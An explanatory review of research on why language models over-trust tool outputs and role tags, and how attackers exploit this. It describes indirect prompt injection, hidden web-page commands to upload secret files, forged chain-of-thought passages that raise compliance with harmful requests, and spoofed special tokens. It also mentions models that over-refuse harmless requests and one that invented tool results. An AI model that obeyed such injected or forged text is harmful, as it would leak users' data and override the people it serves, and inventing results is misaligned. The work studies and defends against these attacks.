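# How language models come to over-trust reliable inputs, and how attackers exploit it

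## What a model reads, and what calibrated trust in it would be

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build these models into assistants and agents that search the web, open files, run programs and send messages. Much of the text these systems read comes from neither their maker nor their user, such as web pages found by a search or emails containing requests. Over-trust is a model's tendency to give such text more weight than its chance of being right justifies. Training is a plausible cause, since the inputs a model sees in training are usually right and checking them rarely helps. Over-trust matters for security because anyone who can forge a trusted input, or insert text into one, may be able to change what the model concludes or does.

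### One stream of tokens

Software cuts all of these inputs into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and joins them into one sequence. That sequence contains instructions, questions, web pages and the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls it "a single continuous stream of tokens".

The stream is a series of messages, each labeled with a role that indicates who sent it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. The model writes assistant messages, and tool messages contain the output of programs. Where a provider offers no separate developer role, the application's builder writes the system message.

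Suppose someone asks an assistant about the weather in Lisbon. The model's input starts with the system message, followed by the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, each described in ordinary text. In OpenAI's sample prompt for its harmony message format, a one-line comment explaining that a function gets the current weather appears a few lines below an instruction to answer in riddles. The user's question comes next. The model then writes its reasoning (the chain of thought) and a message to the weather tool. The application runs the tool, appends the result (the tool return) as a new message, and calls the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

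Each of these routes into the stream is a channel. Retrieved documents have no role of their own. A page the model searched for arrives as a tool return, while a page the user or the application pasted in arrives in a user message. The *Model Spec* describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

Only role tags separate the messages. In harmony, each message opens with a special token (a symbol reserved for formatting), followed by the name of the role. A second special token marks where the content begins, and a third marks where it ends. The application sets the role. OpenAI also lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no model generated, so even a model's record of its own past words depends on what the application put there.

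Ye and colleagues describe how a model should treat text under each tag. Text under the user tag is external and may be hostile, and the model should reply to it. Text under the reasoning tag is the model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on. Text under the tool tag is outside material that the model should use but never obey. A tag is only a few more tokens in the sequence, and nothing in the network enforces these rules, so the tag's effect depends on training.

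### How training gives the tags their force

Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward. The grader may be a program, a person or another model.

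OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes simple exercises. Each contains a message from a high-ranking role, such as an order to answer only yes or no, and a message from a lower-ranking role that tries to get the model to break that order. The model writes the next message, and a short Python script checks whether it followed the higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI preferred scripts because a model acting as judge can make mistakes. It also warns that models learn shortcuts. A classic example is refusing harmless requests because refusing scores well on safety.

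Reward strengthens whatever behavior earned it, including behavior the designer didn't intend. If a search result is correct, a grader that scores only the final answer gives the same score to a model that checked the result and a model that copied it without checking.

### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence and instead followed an instruction inside it. Warning the model about such tricks in advance did not help. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, the visitor can type code in place of a username and the database will run it. Database engineers solved the problem by sending the command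 and the data separately. Willison hoped the same separation would work for language models, but by April 2023 he thought this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on their current architecture.

In Goodside's example, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that a stranger could inject a prompt remotely by planting text where an application was likely to retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and wrote that retrieval "blurs the line between *data* and *instructions*". They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a web page could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar even when the text was invisible to human readers.

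OpenAI responded by teaching models to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models fell for these attacks because they often gave text from strangers the same priority as the system message. Their ranking puts the system message first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only when it fits with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a bot that sells cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but refuse a customer's order to sell a car for a dollar.

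To teach this, Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of training example. The first used compatible instructions. They split a compound request, such as one for a poem in Spanish of a certain length, placed its parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. The second used conflicting instructions, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, but adopted this blunt rule only for browsing and tool use, because a model that ignored all lower-ranking instructions would be useless to its users.

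OpenAI now gives the order of authority as system, developer, user, tool. But under the *Model Spec*, tool returns, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority of their own, and an instruction inside them counts only if someone with authority has delegated it. A user who asks an assistant to carry out the steps on a company wiki has delegated authority to those steps. Even then, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask if one of them is to disable two-factor authentication. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization of the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though manipulation by third parties is now a named source of risk.

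Models learn this ranking partly from deliberate exercises and partly, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), from ordinary chat logs, where the replies almost always comply with the system message. Models therefore come to trust system and user text more than tool output, even where nobody set out to teach them that. This makes mislabeling harmful, because when an application puts hostile text in a privileged role, the model has been trained to give that text more influence.

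### Believing and obeying

The hierarchy ranks instructions, but much of what a model reads contains none. A model can trust an input by believing it or by obeying it. Here, a model believes an input when the input changes which answers the model treats as likely, and obeys an input when it does what the input asks. Both words describe behavior and leave open whether a model has beliefs in any richer sense.

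A user asks who the chancellor of Germany is, and the top search result names somebody who has never held the office. If the model repeats the name, it has believed a false input. The instruction hierarchy doesn't apply here, because the search result gave no instruction. A model can also wrongly obey an input. For example, an agent with access to a user's files may be asked to summarize a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to upload a file of passwords. If the agent uploads the file, it has obeyed text it was only meant to read. Ye and colleagues ran an experiment of this form.

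To behave well, a model often needs one kind of trust without the other. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether a basketball team won, and the search returns two results. One gives the score, and the other contains an instruction to email the conversation to a stranger. The model should use the score and ignore the instruction, although both arrived in the same tool return under the same tag.

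Believing an input and obeying it can also be hard to separate. In a case from the *Model Spec*, a user gives an income and a social security number and asks about a tax credit. A web page recommends a checking service whose URL has fields for both numbers. The page is only giving advice, but a model that believes it will send the user's details to whoever runs the site. A rule against obeying tool outputs does not obviously cover this, because the model would be acting on its user's request with bad information.

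### How far to believe a source

A model should rely on its tools, since refusing to believe them would defeat their purpose, but its reliance should be calibrated. This means weighting each input by its actual chance of being right, including the chance that it was forged. For multiple-choice questions, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes this exact.

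Take a question with four options. Before hearing from the source, the model gives option A a probability p. The source picks the right option with probability r, and when it errs it picks evenly among the three wrong ones. Now it names A. If A is right, the chance of its doing so was r. If A is wrong, A was one of three wrong options it might have landed on, so the chance was (1-r)/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of those two chances:

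new odds = p/(1-p) × r ÷ ((1-r)/3) = p/(1-p) × 3r/(1-r)

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

new log-odds = log(p/(1-p)) + log(3r/(1-r))

The second term is the log-odds shift that the source justifies. It depends only on r, so a calibrated model's log-odds shift by the same amount whether it started out nearly certain or very uncertain. The resulting probabilities still differ widely, as the last three columns show.

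| Source is right (r) | Log-odds shift | A starts at 5% | A starts at 25% | A starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | -1.8 | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 25% | 0 | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| 50% | +1.1 | 14% | 50% | 92% |
| 75% | +2.2 | 32% | 75% | 97% |
| 95% | +4.0 | 75% | 95% | 99.6% |

On a four-option question, a source that is right a quarter of the time does no better than a random guess, so its answer should not change the model's beliefs. If the source is right less often than that, its choice of A is evidence against A. A model that gave A only a 5% chance should raise that to 75% when a source with 95% accuracy chooses A. A model is often right to replace its own answer with a tool's, so an override does not prove over-trust.

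Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) use this formula as the benchmark in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They found that two small models moved toward the named answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as chance. The formula also predicts that the other three options keep their proportions to one another, since each is multiplied by the same factor, (1-r)/3. Guo and colleagues call this kind of change an exponential tilt.

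The benchmark assumes that the model accepts the stated r and that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's own. Real inputs often violate these assumptions. If a web page and the model both got an error from the same encyclopedia, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Guo and colleagues also estimate the model's starting probability by how often it picks an option in repeated runs without a hint. That is a reasonable stand-in for confidence, but a model that picks A in 80% of runs does not necessarily have close to 80% confidence in A.

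Forgery changes r itself. Imagine a search tool that is right 99% of the time when nobody interferes, which earns it a shift of +5.7. If attackers replace one return in twenty with a randomly chosen wrong answer, r drops to about 94% and the shift to +3.9, which is still strong evidence. But attackers choose their targets. On a question where they replace four returns in five, r is about 20%, and the tool's word should count slightly against the answer it names. A model that had learned a single average figure for the tool would be badly wrong on precisely the questions that somebody cared enough to attack. (An attacker who always pushes the same wrong answer also breaks the assumption of evenly spread errors, and one would then have to work out the two chances for that answer separately.)

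No such probability determines when a model should obey an instruction. A web page may be accurate in every line and still have no authority to tell the model to send an email. Probability matters one step earlier, when the model judges whether the text really came from the person it appears to come from. Attackers target that judgment by spoofing, which means forging an input so that it seems to come from a trusted source.

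### Four explanations

Researchers and engineers have put forward four views of why models over-trust some inputs and what would help. The first is that models learned through reward to accept their training inputs without limit, because those inputs were so dependable. The second, from Ye and colleagues, is that models judge who is speaking by how text sounds, whatever its tag, so they give a good imitation the authority of the role it imitates. The third is that models have learned to look for signs of what their grader rewards, and follow any text that seems to supply them. The fourth, represented by Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is that developers should build safeguards into the system around the model instead of relying on the model to learn which text to trust, for instance by never giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send information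 out.

These views can all be partly true. A forged tool return might succeed both because the model has learned to accept whatever tools send back and because it cannot tell a forged return from a real one. An engineer who removes the agent's ability to send files limits the damage in either case.

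## The view that dependable training inputs teach unlimited trust

The log-odds shift that a source justifies, log(3r/(1-r)), has no upper limit. It is 10.3 for a source that is right 99.99% of the time and infinite for one that is always right, because a model should believe a source that never errs whatever it believed before. The argument for blaming over-trust on dependable inputs is that training puts models close to the 100% case. Developers train on tools that work and documents that nobody has tampered with, so a model gains by accepting what it reads and hardly ever loses by it.

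### Why nothing stops the trust from growing

To make the argument precise, suppose a toy network has one adjustable number, w, which is the log-odds shift it gives to whatever answer a tool names. Training adjusts w to reduce the standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Let q be the probability the network gives to the tool's answer after the shift. When that answer is correct, gradient descent raises w in proportion to 1 - q, the probability left for other answers. When it is wrong, gradient descent lowers w in proportion to q.

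With a tool that is right 99% of the time, these pushes balance at the calibrated value, provided the model's starting probabilities are sound. A model that overshoots to w = 10 incurs a large loss on the one example in a hundred where the tool is wrong. If the tool is always right, there is no downward push. The upward push shrinks as the model becomes more certain, but it never reverses, so w keeps growing. Each further unit of w multiplies the training steps needed by about 2.7, and any real training run ends with w at a finite value. Trust is "unlimited" in the sense that nothing in the training data limits it.

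Forgery turns this into a security problem. In an example with invented numbers, a model faces a question with four options. It assigns a probability of 95% to the correct answer, 2% to one particular wrong answer, and 3% to the other two combined. Its search tool was right 99% of the time in training, so the model learned to treat a search result as evidence of 3 × 0.99/0.01, or 297 to 1, for the answer it names. An attacker then forges a search result that names the 2% answer.

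| | Correct answer | Forged answer | Other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Tool weighted at 297 to 1 | 14% | 86% | 0.4% |
| Tool weighted at 24.5 to 1 | 65% | 33% | 2% |

The second row shows a model that keeps its training weight after deployment. That weight is right for training, where an honest tool with that record should overturn a 95% belief. But suppose that 10% of the messages the deployed model receives are forgeries, each naming a wrong answer at random. The tool's real accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%, which justifies odds of only about 24.5 to 1. At that weight, the model still favors the correct answer over the forged one. If the model weights messages by their real accuracy, the two answers become equally probable when attackers forge about one message in twenty. A model that had trained on a perfect tool and reached a weight of 10,000 to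 1 would give the forged answer a probability of 99.5%.

### What happens when training rewards agreement

Real models respond to hints roughly as the toy model would, with a shift that depends little on how they answered without the hint. Guo and colleagues measured this on three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they took 800 questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and picked one option per question, right or wrong. They asked every question with and without a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or a dog favored that option, and sampled each version 200 to 500 times.

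The average shift was about the same for options that started anywhere between 10% and 90%. The other three options roughly kept their proportions to one another, so the responses were close to an exponential tilt. A tilt fitted to each case removed 95% to 99% of the difference between the hinted and unhinted answers. The sizes of the shifts are harder to justify. The dog's hint shifted Qwen's answers by 2.40 on average, which would be appropriate for a source that is right 79% of the time. The professor's hint shifted them by 3.86, which would be appropriate for a source that is right 94% of the time.

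Guo and colleagues write each shift as a sum, α + η, where α depends on the source and η on the particular question and option. The η term matters a great deal. If a dog's hint moved a model strongly on some question, a friend's hint usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. When they estimated η from two sources and used it to predict the effect of the third, their error was about a quarter to a third of the error with α alone.

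To ask where such shifts come from, they split the final response into three parts:

Δ = A + B - C

A is the shift the hint caused before reward training. B is the change reward training made to the model's answer on the hinted prompt, and C is the change it made on the same prompt without the hint. C is subtracted because Δ compares the trained model's answers with and without the hint.

Suppose training gives a reward R whenever the model picks the hinted answer and subtracts a KL penalty with weight β, which developers often include to keep a model from drifting too far from its starting point. In theory, B is then R/β, because the best possible policy adds exactly that amount to the log-odds of the hinted answer, whoever gave the hint.

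Guo and colleagues lacked the training records of the three language models, so they tested this on a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models. They made up 800 questions, each with four possible answers, and two sources of hints. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, and the weak one 25% of the time, no better than chance. In the first phase, the network learned to give each source its proper weight, a shift of 1 for the strong source and 0 for the weak. In the second phase, it received a reward of 1 for choosing the hinted answer, regardless of which source gave the hint, with a KL weight of 0.6. After 5,000 updates, the weak source had gained substantial influence. The strong source still had more because it kept the influence it had gained in the first phase. The network's answers to questions without hints also shifted, although the second phase included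 no such questions.

This experiment rewarded the model for agreeing with the hint, whether or not the hint was right. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, but the two rewards give identical scores when a channel is always right. The second phase therefore stands in for training on perfect inputs.

The gain in trust also has a limit. At the optimum it is R/β, about 1.7 here, however long training runs. If the grader rewards correctness, the source is right with probability r, and the model has no prior preference among the options, the gain is (4r-1)/(3β). With β at 0.6, that is 1.64 for a source that is right 99% of the time and 1.44 for one that is right 90% of the time, whereas Bayes' rule gives 5.7 and 3.3. Training of this kind would cap the trust a source gains and would barely separate a good source from an excellent one. Weakening the penalty raises the cap for every source.

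Guo and colleagues call reward training a "candidate mechanism" and say they have not shown it to be the cause in the language models, which had only 2 to 4 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). They chose the 5,000-update checkpoint because its curves resembled those of the language models, so the resemblance is not independent evidence for this mechanism.

### Changing the training data

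A better test is to change what a model reads in training and see whether its reliance changes. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, did this with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents before each question. In one version, all eight documents came from the question's field and carried useful information; in another, four did, and in a third, none did. The amount of text stayed about the same, so only its usefulness varied.

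Models trained with useful documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this pattern "context addiction". To check whether the loss without documents was only a reaction to an unfamiliar format, they tested every model with eight irrelevant documents. Models trained with eight useful documents were still 3.7 to 7.5 points less accurate than those trained with no useful documents.

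In the toy model, only the weight on the tool changes. The drop in accuracy without documents shows that the fallback, what the model can achieve from its own knowledge, changes too. A model that can read the answer in a document has less need to store it, and so has weaker knowledge to set against a false document. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove a modest version of this: giving a predictor more context can never raise the minimum information about the task that its parameters must hold to reach a given accuracy. The proof shows that a model can manage with less stored information, but not whether training will find that solution.

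They then trained parts of the network separately. Models trained only in their attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, used supporting documents better but also followed misleading ones more often. Those trained only in their feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts, performed better without documents. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* likewise finds that models trained with supplied text rely more on such text and less on their stored knowledge.

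*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) varied how reliable the documents were, whereas the experiments above varied how useful they were. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on invented definitions, each stating that a random string was an alias for a famous person. Every definition opened with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions under the reliable tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions under the unreliable tag contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions under both tags, with nothing else to show which were true. The model absorbed more from definitions under the reliable tag, and the gap widened as the researchers made the tags more consistent. When the tags were almost perfectly consistent, the model absorbed false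 definitions under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag.

That last result is the predicted kind of over-trust, though it concerns what a model learns into its parameters, not how it treats a document it is reading. On one test, where the model was asked directly whom an alias stood for, it did better with definitions under a new tag than under the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. Part of the overall effect may be learned distrust of the unreliable tag.

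### The same instruction through different channels

If training determines how much a model trusts each channel, a finished model's obedience to an instruction should depend on the channel that delivers it. Syed and Yasaei (2026) looked for this effect in *Same Payload, Different Channel*. They wrote 98 cases in which the same malicious instruction, such as one to read a private key, reached the model either in the user's message or through a tool. The tool route was a tool's description in 74 cases and a tool return in 24. An attack succeeded if the model made the call the attacker wanted. The model had the same tools available either way, which was an important control because having tools available raised compliance with malicious messages by more than 20 points.

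The study covered ten models with public parameters. Five were "agent-native", meaning the maker's documentation presents tool use as a main goal of post-training, and five were general. On average, both groups obeyed instructions less often when they came through the tool route than when they came in the user's message. The gap was 11.6 percentage points for the agent-native models and 35.8 for the general models. The difference between the groups came mostly from the 50 cases that simply planted an instruction in a description, where the gaps were 7.1 and 44.0 points.

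This looks like the effect of training on dependable tools. But the discount is the difference between two success rates, and averaging each rate over the models in a group shows a different pattern.

| | Obeyed in user's message | Obeyed through tools | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-trained models | 52.5% | 40.9% | 11.6 points |
| General models | 77.7% | 41.9% | 35.8 points |

The agent-trained and general models obeyed malicious instructions from tools about equally often. Nearly all of the gap comes from the agent-trained models complying less when the instructions were in the user's message. They may have learned to trust tools more relative to users, or their makers may have trained them more heavily to refuse harmful requests. All five agent-trained models date from 2025, while three of the general ones date from 2024.

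A correlation across ten models cannot separate these causes, because the models come from several companies and differ in data, safety training and age as well as tool training. The labels are based on what each maker advertises, which only roughly indicates what the model was trained to do. Within the agent-trained group, scores range from 10.5 points more obedience to tools than to users (GPT-OSS 120B) to 42.2 points less (Qwen3 Next 80B). Two of the five models in that group are OpenAI's, and without them the gap between the groups shrinks from 24 points to under 14. Syed and Yasaei still found a gap when they used a statistical model that allows for differences between individual models and cases, and when they adjusted for model size. Chance and size are therefore unlikely explanations, but the other differences could still account for the gap. Showing that tool training is the cause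 would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

Syed and Yasaei found that agent-trained models obeyed malicious instructions in 53.3% of cases when the instructions were in descriptions and 6.7% when they were in returns. For general models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. They describe the content as the same in both places, but the rates come from separate sets of 50 and 24 cases, so differences in the attacks may account for part of the gap.

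A simple version of the dependable-inputs view does not predict that these models would obey tool returns least, since a model trained as an agent reads many returns and most of them are sound. Distinguishing belief from obedience would reconcile the view with this result. A model that uses a return well in training is rewarded for believing it but seldom has to follow instructions in it, whereas it must follow a tool's description to call the tool correctly. On that reading, a model learns a different kind of trust for each channel, depending on how the channel was useful in training. Syed and Yasaei also suggest that each model's profile reflects which channels its training taught it to trust, but they did not test this.

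The researchers examined the internal activations of two of the models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, which discounted tools by 39.1 points. They wrote a harmless version of the same length for each of the 50 planted descriptions, then trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to tell the malicious text from the harmless. Probes tested on the channel they were trained on did this well, with 87% to 99% accuracy in Llama, but a probe trained on user messages did little better than chance on tool descriptions. Neither network seems to have one simple signal for "malicious" that covers both channels.

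Activation patching then tested which activations affect the output. The researchers ran the model on a harmless prompt, but at one layer replaced the last token's activation with the one from the malicious prompt. At layers 48 and 64 of Llama's 80, this moved the output toward what the malicious prompt produces, and the reverse swap had the opposite effect. At layer 32 neither swap had an effect. The two prompts led to different first tokens in only six of the 50 pairs, which is a small sample. In those six, swapping at layer 48 or 64 changed the token five times in one direction and six in the other. In GPT-OSS the effect rose steadily from the first layer to the last, where it had to be complete because the final activation determines the next token.

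Syed and Yasaei conclude that both models encode the relevant information in a form that simple probes miss. The pattern is much the same in the model that favors tools and the one that discounts them, so it does not explain why they differ or connect the difference to training.

### When training lowers reliance

The most serious problem for this view is that training on accurate text can make models rely less on the text they are given. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) followed three models of about 7 billion parameters through instruction tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. At intervals, they gave the models passages that contradicted well-known facts and counted how often the answers followed the passage. With Llama 2 on one common dataset, the rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell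 to about 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving. Reliance also rose and then fell in the other models and datasets.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Reliance still fell when they removed training examples about the facts they were testing, and when they kept only examples that came with a passage. It even fell when they trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. SQuAD should be close to ideal for building trust if the dependable-inputs view is right.

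The drop in reliance depended on whether the model needed the passage. For each example, Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model could predict the answer without the passage, and removed the quarter it predicted best. Reliance on the passage then hardly fell during tuning, and on SQuAD it did not fall at all. They explain this as a competition between two kinds of example. Early in tuning, examples that the model cannot answer without the passage produce most of the loss, so training increases its use of the passage. Once it has learned to use the passage, more of the remaining loss comes from examples whose answers it can already partly predict, and it can reduce that loss by relying on its memory. For a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, they prove that attention to the passage first rises and then falls.

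The toy model partly reflects this, because its upward push on trust equals the model's remaining doubt about the answer. A correct tool return therefore adds almost no trust when the model already knew the answer. Experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues also support this. They trained small networks on four artificial tasks, with worked examples that were always correct. As the number of examples increased, the networks relied on them more for simple operations on bits and strings, but reliance hardly changed for modular arithmetic and a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers suggest that reliance grew where copying the pattern was easier than learning the rule.

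Training therefore builds strong reliance on a channel only when the channel is both needed and dependable. Much of what an agent reads comes through such channels. For example, an agent needs a tool to get today's weather or the output of a program it has just written, and training does little to teach it to doubt what the tool reports. This account predicts that a model will most resist a forged tool result when the result concerns old facts the model has learned well.

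Models can also come to rely less on the text users supply, because few training examples require it. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models got worse at using such text. Examples that depended on it were rare in all three tuning datasets the researchers checked, which fits the idea that the models had learned to give it less weight. This counts against the claim that training always increases trust, but it supports the broader idea that reliance follows the training data.

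Models also sometimes ignore the information they are given or don't look it up. *Harnessing the Unseen (2025)* reports that when a supplied text contradicted models' memory, they relied on memory more often as the text got longer. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model? (2026)*, a model coordinating other agents without explicit reasoning often settled on a plausible guess from memory without checking it, though in other cases a search result made it drop a correct answer. In a case from *AgentAbstain (2026)*, the instructions required a verification tool that was missing, and Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls and invented the results. The unchecked guesses and invented results are failures to consult a tool, which could occur even in a model that accepted every tool output.

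The amount of trust also varies with the tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools (2026)* measured how often agents adopted a corrupted tool result on questions they answered correctly without the tool. The average was 56.4% for search, 33.5% for running code and 26.8% for an answer from another agent. A model with unlimited trust would adopt nearly all corrupted results from all three.

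## The view that models cannot tell who is speaking

Trusting a channel is safe only if outsiders cannot write to it. An attacker who edits a web page cannot control the role tag on the tool return that delivers it. But the tag protects much less than it seems to if models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. Ye and colleagues call this failure role confusion.

The trusted channel they study most closely is the model's own reasoning. If a model learns to trust dependable inputs, it should learn to trust its own reasoning a great deal, since reward strengthens reasoning that leads to good answers and nobody normally tampers with that reasoning during training. This could explain why a model trusts its reasoning, and role confusion could explain how that trust extends to a stranger's text.

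### How a role probe works

To test the idea, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a network internally assigns to a piece of text. A probe trained on activations from real conversations could score perfectly by learning the style and ignoring the tag, because text under the user tag sounds like a user and text under the reasoning tag sounds like analysis.

They solved this by holding the text constant. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from the kind of general text used in pretraining, and made five copies of each. One copy went inside system tags, and the others inside user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They ran every copy through the model and recorded the activation h at each token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves. The probe then learned to predict the tag from a single token's activation:

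P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Each role has its own list of weights, w, and an offset, b, and the sum runs over all the roles. Because the five copies contain the same words, the probe cannot use wording to identify the role and has to find the trace that a tag leaves on the text after it. The researchers also added random filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

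They call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, and define "Userness", "Toolness" and the rest in the same way.

The researchers first tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. When they deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which labeled all of it as the user's text, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

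The pattern held for other roles and models. In tests on 200 real conversations and four open models, moving user-style text from user tags to tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would be, lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points, to between 76% and 88%. Toolness never reached 20%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags feed the same internal feature, and that style outweighs tags when they conflict. But they accepted a probe only if it identified tags accurately on neutral text, so tags do determine the perceived speaker when the wording gives no hint of one. A linear probe also reads only certain directions in the activations, so the network could hold a record of the tag elsewhere that is less affected by style. Ye and colleagues concede in a footnote that the two features are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

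### Forged reasoning

If text can gain a role's authority just by sounding like that role, an attacker should be able to forge a model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues had a second model write a passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that a harmful request was permissible, and sent it with the request in an ordinary user message. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025 on 313 harmful requests. The models complied 0% to 4% of the time without the forged passage and about 60% of the time on average with it. With the passage, the rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models.

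Forged reasoning also worked when it reached the model through a tool. Agents summarized web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding a forged justification raised the success rate to 56% to 70% on every model.

Two variations tested why the forgeries worked. In one, the passage gave an absurd reason for complying, such as the color of the user's shirt. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that had weighed the passage as a stranger's argument should have rejected it. In the other variation, a second model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose and kept the argument. Success fell from 61% to 10%. Sentence structure had the largest effect of any single feature, and changing only that cut success to 26%. (The researchers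 attribute this breakdown to gpt-oss-20b, although elsewhere they put that model's overall rate above 80%.)

These variations show that style drives compliance, but they don't show that the model mistakes the text for its own. OpenAI trained o4-mini and the gpt-oss models to reason about safety policies before answering. These models might have learned to act on any passage that reads like a completed policy review, without representing who wrote it. The evidence against this explanation comes from the probes. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages.

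### From measured confusion to successful attacks

Role confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues took 626 forgeries, half in the original style and half rewritten, and sorted them into groups by CoTness. The attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Much of that rise may reflect the difference between the two versions, since the original forgeries score higher on both CoTness and attack success.

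Their agent experiment is a better test because the malicious command never changed. They put it inside 212 wrappers that varied in formatting and claimed source, and ran 1,000 attacks on gpt-oss-20b. They measured Userness only on the command's tokens. The attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. In a regression that controlled for the claimed source, the effect of Userness was 6.0 in log-odds, so ten more points of Userness nearly doubled the odds of success (e^0.6 is about 1.8). This shows that confusion varies with more than style, since simply stating that text comes from the user can also raise it. However, all 1,000 attacks were on the one model that ordinary injections had often fooled.

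A probe can predict a model's behavior without identifying its cause. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations which of two conflicting instructions it would follow, and reached a balanced accuracy of up to 0.97. The paper treats high accuracy as unsurprising, because a model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere. Three standard methods also found three different directions in the activations, so the direction a probe finds need not be the one the network uses. Ye and colleagues changed the text, but showing that role confusion causes obedience would require changing the role signal inside the network while keeping the text the same.

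### Content cues and structural cues

Other experiments show that role tags influence models more than the probes suggest. These tags contain special tokens that only the application should be able to produce. If an attacker types an imitation of one into a web page, the software may encode it as the real special token or as several ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) compared these encodings, which leave the visible text identical. The real token raised attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. Because using several ordinary tokens also lengthens the input, a control split ordinary words elsewhere into the same number of extra tokens.

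Style cannot explain a difference between two prompts with the same text. In these attacks, the model follows a genuine marker that the software should never have produced. In every pair Zhan and colleagues compared, the instruction-tuned model preferred real markers more strongly than the base model did, which suggests that post-training gives the markers much of their effect. On Qwen3-8B, the real token added only 8 points, because the model recognized the forged turn from its text while reasoning. With that reasoning suppressed, the token added 50 points. Syed and Yasaei found that models discounted the same instruction when it came from a tool, which also suggests that wording alone does not determine how a model responds.

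In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) measured content cues (the style and meaning of a message) separately from structural cues (the markers and role names around it). In their "Who Said What" tests, they gave the model a conversation, picked a snippet that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing that snippet was a tool result. They then compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

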